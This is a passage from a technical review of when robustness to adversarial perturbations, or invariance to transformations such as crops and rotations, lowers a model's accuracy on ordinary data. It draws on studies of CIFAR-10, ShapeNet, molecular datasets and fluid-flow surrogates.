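With enough labelled examples to determine all three weights, the error would be zero. Unlabelled inputs also help because they show that x₂ varies a lot, so changing its weight alters many predictions. Robust self-training, the method that Carmon and colleagues used with extra photographs, keeps the robust model's predictions on unlabelled inputs close to those of the ordinary model. In the example, this gives weights of (0.9, 0.1, 1) and an error of 0.1, lower than that of either earlier model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear regression without label noise,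 and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
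| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Using the unlabelled images in both ordinary and robust training shrank the gap in clean accuracy between them by about two fifths, from 7.9 to 4.6 points. For smaller perturbations, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training on the labelled images alone, whatever the size of the labelled set.

Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduces clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grows. But in earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Both trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues on simulated tasks, in which the harm from training against small perturbations first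 grew with the amount of data and then shrank to nothing. When the perturbations were large enough to change the correct answer, the harm remained even with unlimited data.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent, at least for standard image datasets. They measured the distance between the closest training images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, about seven times the usual ε of 0.031. On SVHN it was 0.094, about three times the usual ε, after they excluded three faulty images.

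If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give every image the label of the class with the nearest member. A perturbation of size r or less leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so this classifier is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

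However, building their ideal classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, which no training set provides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an ordinary learner reaches 100% test accuracy by using the sign of a single number. It argues that these conditions don't guarantee that the robust classifier can be learned from data.

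The distance between classes in a dataset also doesn't show that perturbations preserve the label. On MNIST, the closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice 0.3, so a classifier could keep the original label for all of those images under any perturbation up to ε = 0.3. But at this ε, people gave a new label to 21% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program altered. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would be too invariant, because it would still give those digits their original label.

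*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues more broadly that robustness requires invariance across environments, while accuracy benefits from using every useful correlation. It proposes relying on causal features, but in Nastl and Hardt's tests on real tabular data, models using only causal features did no better than models using all available features.

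### The gap in clean accuracy today

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones in July 2026. In the table, the gap to the best ordinary model covers only the ten most robust models on each benchmark. The last column compares all the robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark | Best ordinary model | Ten most robust, average | Gap in points | Average gap for similar architectures |
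|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | 93.65% | 5.85 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.08% | 74.87% | 21.21 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet | 91.00% | 77.94% | 13.06 | 8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much robustness reduces clean accuracy, because that model may also have a better architecture or more training data. The last column avoids much of this problem, but it includes old and weak robust models. On ImageNet, its ordinary models also use older training recipes, which makes the gap look smaller. Across the whole comparison, Bunzel found only two robust models with higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points or less.

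Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the loss of clean accuracy is not inherent to robust training. RobustBench lists a TRADES network from 2019 with 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy. The best network by Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 93.7% and 73.7%. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary and a robust classifier, reaches 95.2% and 69.7%. Its clean accuracy is slightly above the 94.8% of the leaderboard's ordinary network but well below that of the best ordinary model. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports improving both clean and robust accuracy, but only relative to other adversarial training, not ordinary training.

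The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, where the best robust network on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so limited data could explain much of the difference. Many of its classes also look more alike, so a classifier may depend more on fine details that a small perturbation can change. Training on far more CIFAR-100 images at the same ε would help separate these explanations, since only the part of the gap caused by limited data should disappear.

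## When does invariance to transformations lower accuracy on ordinary data?

Training against small perturbations nearly always lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Invariance to crops, rotations or new viewpoints often raises it, but beyond a certain point, more invariance lowers it. Zhu and colleagues measured that point for one network and one kind of transformation.

### Turning up the penalty

They trained a ResNet18 on all their ShapeNet images with the consistency penalty from the first section. The penalty has weight λ and here compares the network's outputs for two views of the same object. In the table, consistency is the share of test images whose prediction stays the same under the worst change of viewpoint. The last column is the clean error plus the inconsistency rate. By the first section's inequality, the worst-case error can't exceed this sum.

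| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points | Consistency | Highest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 91.81% | 8.19 | 62.0% | 46.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 92.77% | 7.21 | 74.8% | 32.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 93.87% | 6.11 | 83.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.3 | 99.98% | 94.23% | 5.76 | 85.1% | 20.7% |
| 1 | 99.58% | 94.68% | 4.90 | 86.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 97.74% | 94.48% | 3.26 | 88.2% | 17.4% |
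| 10 | 95.67% | 93.56% | 2.11 | 89.2% | 17.2% |
| 100 | 92.89% | 91.85% | 1.03 | 89.8% | 18.3% |

Test accuracy is training accuracy minus the gap, so the penalty raises test accuracy as long as it shrinks the gap by more than it lowers training accuracy. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the gap shrinks by 3.3 points and training accuracy falls by only 0.4. Between λ = 1 and λ = 100, the gap shrinks by another 3.9 points, but training accuracy falls by 6.7, which leaves test accuracy almost the same as at λ = 0.

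A generalization bound by Zhu and colleagues has the same two parts. It holds with high probability for transformations that form a group:

test error ≤ average over training examples of the largest loss on any version of the example + 4 · complexity + terms that shrink as the training set grows

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures the models' capacity to fit noise. Adding transformations to the set lowers it, because fewer models are invariant to all of them, but raises the training loss, because the model has more versions of each example to get right. The bound concerns the choice of transformations, not λ, and nobody has calculated it for this network. It therefore explains why accuracy can rise and then fall, but not why it peaks at λ = 1.

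### Shifted data probably call for a higher weight

The networks trained with λ = 0 and λ = 100 have nearly the same clean accuracy, but they differ greatly when the viewpoint changes. Worst-case error is at least the inconsistency rate, so it is at least 38.0% for the network with λ = 0. For the network with λ = 100, it is at most 18.3%.

The inequality also suggests that the best weight for shifted data is higher than the best weight for clean data, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this inference. Clean error is at its minimum at the best weight for clean data, so a slightly higher weight barely raises it. The higher weight still lowers the inconsistency rate, so the sum of the two falls. In the table, clean error is lowest at λ = 1 and the sum is lowest at λ = 10, although the sums for λ = 3 and λ = 10 are too close to rank.

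If only a share q of the test images appear in their worst view, the error is at most clean error + q · inconsistency rate. This upper bound is lower for λ = 3 than for λ = 1 once q exceeds roughly 17%, but the actual error may not be. The ranges for worst-case error overlap, at 13.1% to 18.4% for λ = 1 and 10.8% to 17.2% for λ = 10.

A developer who chooses λ by accuracy on familiar validation images would pick 1, even if the model will later be used on images from new viewpoints. Invariant risk minimization had the same problem in DomainBed, where choosing the penalty using familiar data made it too weak for the shift.

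### Three ways to lose accuracy

Zhu and colleagues name two conditions for keeping training error low. The transformations must preserve the correct labels, and the class of models must be rich enough to contain one that is both invariant and accurate. Even when both conditions hold, invariance can lower accuracy by removing information that the model could have used.

- **The correct answer changes.** A tight crop of a photograph of a car may show only a wheel.
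- **The answer stays the same, but the model loses a clue.** Suppose all the bowls in a dataset open upwards and all the lampshades open downwards. An overturned bowl is still a bowl, but a model that ignores orientation has to distinguish bowls from lampshades by shape alone.
- **The model is too limited.** Crops helped ResNet18 on ShapeNet, but they cost a plain network with two hidden layers almost ten points when training images were few.

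The digits 6 and 9 illustrate two ways that invariance to rotation lowers accuracy on ordinary upright digits. If an upside-down 6 counts as a 9, turning the digit over changes the correct answer. If it still counts as a 6, the correct answer stays the same, but a model that ignores orientation can no longer easily tell a 6 from a 9.

The fall in accuracy beyond λ = 1 looks like the third kind of loss. A new viewpoint doesn't change what an object is. A network that classified every view confidently and correctly would have a classification loss and a penalty both close to zero, so it would be close to the best solution at every λ. Training accuracy was 92.89% at λ = 100, so training didn't find such a network. Perhaps a ResNet18 can't represent one. A heavy penalty may also steer training towards low-confidence predictions, which easily match across views.

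### Crops that hurt particular classes

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls sharply. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, report that the augmentation strength that is best on average can lead to very low accuracy on individual classes. The harm can also carry over to other tasks. They applied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Its accuracy on one class was 70% when the ImageNet training was done without random crops and 30% when it was done with them.

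Bouchacourt and colleagues found no pattern in the ImageNet classes that crops harm most consistently. Accuracy fell by 22 points on cassette players, 21 on maillots (a kind of swimsuit) and 14 on academic gowns. The harmed classes were hardly more similar in meaning to each other than to the classes that crops helped.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found the pattern by looking at which classes the network confused. They trained ResNet-50 networks with crops of varying strength, the strongest of which could keep as little as 8% of the image. A crop of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, so a network trained on such crops learns to output "car" for pictures of wheels. Augmenting the "car" images therefore lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class.

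This explains why, when Balestriero and colleagues applied augmentation only to the classes that benefit from it, accuracy on the other classes still fell. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the augmentation of the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as crops became stronger. This raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.5%.

Much of the harm also came from ImageNet's labels. Many of its photographs show several objects or fit several classes, but the original labels allow only one answer. For the 50 classes that strong crops hurt most, average accuracy fell by 5% under the original labels, but by only 1% when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every label that human annotators had judged correct. Accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected ones, the strongest crops gave the best result for that class. Crops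 had mostly changed which of several acceptable answers the network gave. Even under the corrected labels, 37 classes lost more than four points, though none lost more than eleven.

### A test for preferred orientation

Whether invariance discards a useful clue depends on the data. If objects appear in all orientations equally often, orientation reveals nothing about them. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a dataset is evenly distributed in this way. The test needs no labels and no knowledge of how the dataset was made.

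1. Divide the dataset into a training part and a test part, and split each part into two halves.
2. Rotate every item in one half of each part by a random amount, and leave the other half as it is.
3. Train a small network on the training part to tell rotated items from unrotated ones.
4. Measure the network's accuracy on the test part. Lawrence and colleagues call this number m.

If the data have no preferred orientation, rotating them makes no difference and m is about 50%. If every item has one recognizable orientation, m can approach 100%. With a finite set of r transformations, the highest possible value for the versions of a single object is

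m = 1 − ½ · Σᵢ min(1/r, θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the share of the data in orientation i. For upright digits and quarter turns, r is 4 and one θᵢ is 1, so the limit is 87.5%. It is below 100% because one random quarter turn in four leaves the digit upright, and nobody could recognize those digits as rotated. On MNIST, the network reached 86.9%.

Preferred orientation was very common. m was 93.9% for ModelNet40, a collection of 3D object models in 40 classes, 98.3% for QM9, a set of about 133,000 small molecules, and 99.3% for molecules on catalyst surfaces. In simulations of moving molecules, it ranged from 79.8% for ethanol to 97.9% for aspirin. Molecules have no natural upright position, so these orientations probably come from the software or conventions used to prepare the data. The same test also detects a preferred order. For crystals written out as text for a language model, m was 95% when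 the atoms were shuffled. Other researchers had already found that such shuffling made a language model generate worse crystals.

### Where equivariance helped anyway

Lawrence and colleagues compared ordinary training, training on random rotations and a network with built-in symmetry, testing each on data in their original orientation. Invariance might lower accuracy on all these datasets, because transformed training data no longer resemble the test data. The rows for molecules give average errors in each quantity's usual unit, so lower is better.

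| Dataset and task | m | Ordinary training | Random rotations in training | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| MNIST, accuracy | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| QM7b, error in dipole direction and size | 89.7% | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| QM7b, error in polarizability | 89.7% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| QM9, error in dipole size | 98.3% | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
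| QM9, error in energy gap | 98.3% | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.151 |
| QM9, error in heat capacity | 98.3% | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.110 |

Built-in symmetry lowered accuracy substantially on ModelNet40 and slightly on MNIST. It usually helped on QM9 and on QM7b, a smaller set of molecules, even though QM9 has the highest m in the table. But for four measures of a molecule's total energy in QM9, the network with built-in symmetry had about twice the error of the ordinary one, though these results varied a lot between runs.

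Ignoring a preferred orientation lowers accuracy only if the orientation helps to predict the label, so Lawrence and colleagues designed a second test. A small equivariant network with random, untrained weights assigns an orientation to each item. Another small network then predicts the label from that orientation alone, once with the original data and once with randomly rotated data. The ratio of the two results measures how informative the orientation is, and a ratio of 1 means that it is useless.

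For ModelNet40, the second network predicted the class correctly 12.5% of the time with the original data and 8.9% with rotated data, a ratio of 1.41. For the three QM9 tasks in the table, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. As a check, Lawrence and colleagues rotated the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis, which reveals most of the answer. The ratio rose from 1.03 to about 3.5. With ordinary training, the error was then 0.037, slightly lower than the 0.041 of the equivariant network, which can't use the alignment.

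The second test fits the results well, but only on a few datasets, and Lawrence and colleagues have not established how high the ratio must be before imposing symmetry lowers accuracy. The test also did poorly on MNIST, probably because four orientations carry little information about which of ten digits an image shows.

It doesn't explain why symmetry helps on QM9, where orientation is useless but nearly every molecule is already aligned. Symmetry may help there because the same small group of atoms can occur at many angles within aligned molecules, and a network with built-in symmetry has to learn that group only once. When Lawrence and colleagues cut out small neighbourhoods of atoms, m dropped from 98.3% to 65.9%. But m also dropped on ModelNet40, to 55.6% for patches of ten points, and symmetry still lowered accuracy there, so unaligned parts alone are not enough for symmetry to help.

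Limited capacity may account for some of the loss on ModelNet40. The network in the table has about 0.8 million parameters and lost 16 points of accuracy when trained on random rotations. A different transformer with 4.7 million parameters lost about eight, from 84.5% to 76.8%. The two networks differ in more than size, so the comparison is only weak evidence that capacity matters.

How much the loss matters depends on how often rotated objects occur in use. On randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects, the ordinary network was 16.9% accurate and the network trained on rotations was 62.4% accurate. By these figures, training on rotations gives higher overall accuracy once more than about 26% of the objects are randomly rotated. On MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 40.7% on rotated digits, and training on rotations lowered accuracy on unrotated digits by only 1.2 points, so the threshold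 is about 2%.

### When the true function is invariant and augmentation still hurts

Elesedy and Zaidi's proof that averaging over the orbit lowers error assumes that all versions of an input are equally likely. Lawrence and colleagues studied linear regression without this assumption. In their setup, the learner has n examples, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of d features plus noise with variance σ². The sum depends only on an invariant part of the input, which has d₀ dimensions.

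If n is larger than d + 1, training on all transformed copies always helps. The expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

without augmentation: σ²d / (n − d − 1)

with augmentation: σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1)

With 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant dimensions, these are 1.02σ² and 0.11σ².

Averaging an ordinary model's predictions over transformations of the input after training can make them far less accurate. Suppose two features are almost always equal, and the transformation flips the sign of the second. The true weights are (1, 0), but the data determine little more than the sum of the weights, so training might return (4, −3). This model is accurate on ordinary inputs, because 4x − 3x = x. Averaging over sign flips removes the second weight, so the model then predicts 4x instead of x. This error can grow without limit as the correlation between the features gets stronger.

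Augmentation during training can also hurt accuracy when a model has more features than examples, as most neural networks do. Lawrence and colleagues proved this for data in which a small number of invariant features are strongly correlated with features that are not invariant. Applying their formulas to 100 examples, 500 features, 200 invariant dimensions and 50 correlated pairs gives an expected error that approaches 1.25σ² without augmentation and 2σ² with it as the correlation becomes perfect. A model with this many features fits the noise in its training labels exactly and spreads the resulting error over the features that hardly vary. Augmentation leaves fewer of these features, so each absorbs more noise.

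This kind of failure can occur even when the data have no preferred orientation. In this setting, an augmented model's error on perfectly symmetric data grows without limit as the number of invariant dimensions approaches the number of examples. These results apply to regression with almost no penalty on large weights, and a suitable penalty would probably reduce the harm.

### Air around cars and blood in arteries

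Equivariant networks seem well suited to fluid flow, because its equations are the same in every direction. *Symmetry in the Wild* (Rygiel, Suk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks that replace slow flow simulations, comparing an ordinary transformer, the same transformer trained on random rotations, and an equivariant version. The table shows each network's error on data in the original orientation, as a percentage of the overall size of the true values.

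| Dataset and predicted quantity | Ordinary | Random rotations in training | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, air pressure | 5.30% | 6.23% | 6.31% |
| Cars, air velocity | 1.31% | 2.38% | 2.19% |
| Heart arteries, blood velocity | 2.02% | 1.37% | 0.98% |
| Brain aneurysms, blood velocity | 25.5% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Aortic aneurysms, blood velocity | 57.5% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| Aortic aneurysms, friction on the vessel wall | 71.5% | 44.6% | 38.4% |

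For cars, equivariance raised the error by 19% for pressure and 67% for velocity. All the cars face the same way in a simulated wind tunnel, and the wind always comes from the front at the same speed. The ordinary network can learn the wind direction as a fixed direction in its coordinates, while the equivariant network has to infer from each car's shape which end is the front. Rygiel and colleagues point out that the symmetry of the equations carries over to the prediction task only if the inflow and other conditions rotate with the object, and that it matters whether the network receives those conditions as input.

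Equivariance lowered the error in every blood-flow comparison. This was expected for the brain aneurysms, which have no common orientation, but equivariance also helped on the heart arteries and aortas, which are partly aligned, with their inlets pointing the same way. Alignment alone therefore doesn't determine whether equivariance helps. Neither does the amount of data, since there were about 8,500 training simulations of brain aneurysms and only 100 aortas in all. The equivariant transformer also differs from the ordinary one in its layers and width, but training the ordinary transformer on rotations changed the error in the same direction in every row, so symmetry probably causes much of the effect.

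Other work on fluids is consistent with this. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* studied shallow water in closed basins and decaying turbulence, where no outside flow sets a direction, and found that symmetry consistently improved predictions. Most of the experiments in *A robust and stable hybrid neural network/finite element method for 2D flows* (2026) left out rotated training data because the main flow always ran in the same direction. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) adds that symmetry can be useful even when the flow itself has none. Flow near a wall looks different in different directions, but a network that fills in fine detail from a coarse version of the flow should still follow equations that treat all directions alike.

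### Limiting the range of augmentation

A designer can train a network on a limited range of rotations instead of none or all of them. Rygiel and colleagues trained the ordinary car network on rotations up to various limits and tested it on others. The table shows the error in pressure.

| Rotations in training | Original orientation | Up to 15° | Up to 30° | Up to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.30% | 50.3% | 78.6% | 101% |
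| Up to 15° | 5.62% | 5.63% | 8.31% | 3,032% |
| Up to 30° | 5.77% | 5.79% | 5.82% | 753% |
| Up to 90° | 6.20% | 6.20% | 6.21% | 6.22% |
| Up to 180° | 6.23% | 6.23% | 6.23% | 6.22% |

Training on rotations of up to 15 degrees raised the error on aligned cars by only 0.32 points, about a third of the increase from unlimited rotations, and reduced the error on slightly tilted cars from 50.3% to 5.63%. This is a very good trade-off if cars never tilt further. If they do, the error can be higher than without any augmentation. When rotations went up to 90 degrees, the network trained on up to 15 degrees did 30 times worse than a network that predicts zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%.

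The right range of transformations is often unknown, and some methods try to learn it from the data. Lawrence and colleagues reused their orientation test to do this. The network from the test estimated how likely each rotated version of a training image was to be an original, and they augmented only with versions that scored above 0.45. They tried this with 1,000 MNIST images in three settings: all digits rotated, only the digits 3, 4 and 5 rotated, and no digits rotated. In each setting, accuracy was close to that of full augmentation or no augmentation, whichever was better. This is a small trial on an easy task, but it shows that one rule can adapt to different datasets.

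Augerino, a method by Benton and colleagues, learns the range of augmentation together with the network's weights. Residual pathway priors, by Finzi and colleagues, make the symmetry approximate by adding an unconstrained path next to each equivariant layer and favouring the equivariant one. The network can then depart from the symmetry when the data warrant it. But relaxing a symmetry doesn't always help. With limited data, the fully Lorentz-equivariant jet classifier did better than the partly equivariant one.

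### Choosing transformations before training

To help designers decide which transformations to use, Zhu and colleagues propose choosing those with the smallest sample covering number, which is the smallest number of training images from which the transformations can approximately recreate the rest. To estimate it, they first take every pair of images and find the smallest distance between any version of one and any version of the other. They then check whether going through a third image gives a shorter distance. Finally, they use a clustering algorithm to look for a small set of images such that every other image is within a chosen distance of one in the set. Finding the smallest such set exactly is too hard in general, so the estimate may be too high but never too low.

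The choice of transformation can greatly affect accuracy. With 1,000 training images per class, accuracy was 6.7 points higher with crops than with flips on CIFAR-10, and 4.9 points higher with 3D views than with rotations on ShapeNet. Ranking the transformations by covering number identified the better one both times. The calculation needs no labels or training, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of images, so Zhu and colleagues ran it on samples of 800 to 1,000.

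The covering number estimates only how much invariance can shrink the generalization gap. It doesn't account for whether a crop leaves only the wheel of a car or whether orientation was a useful clue. It is also the same for every model, even though crops harmed the plain network and helped the ResNet18. A developer therefore still has to check the choice of transformations on validation data with the model that will be used.
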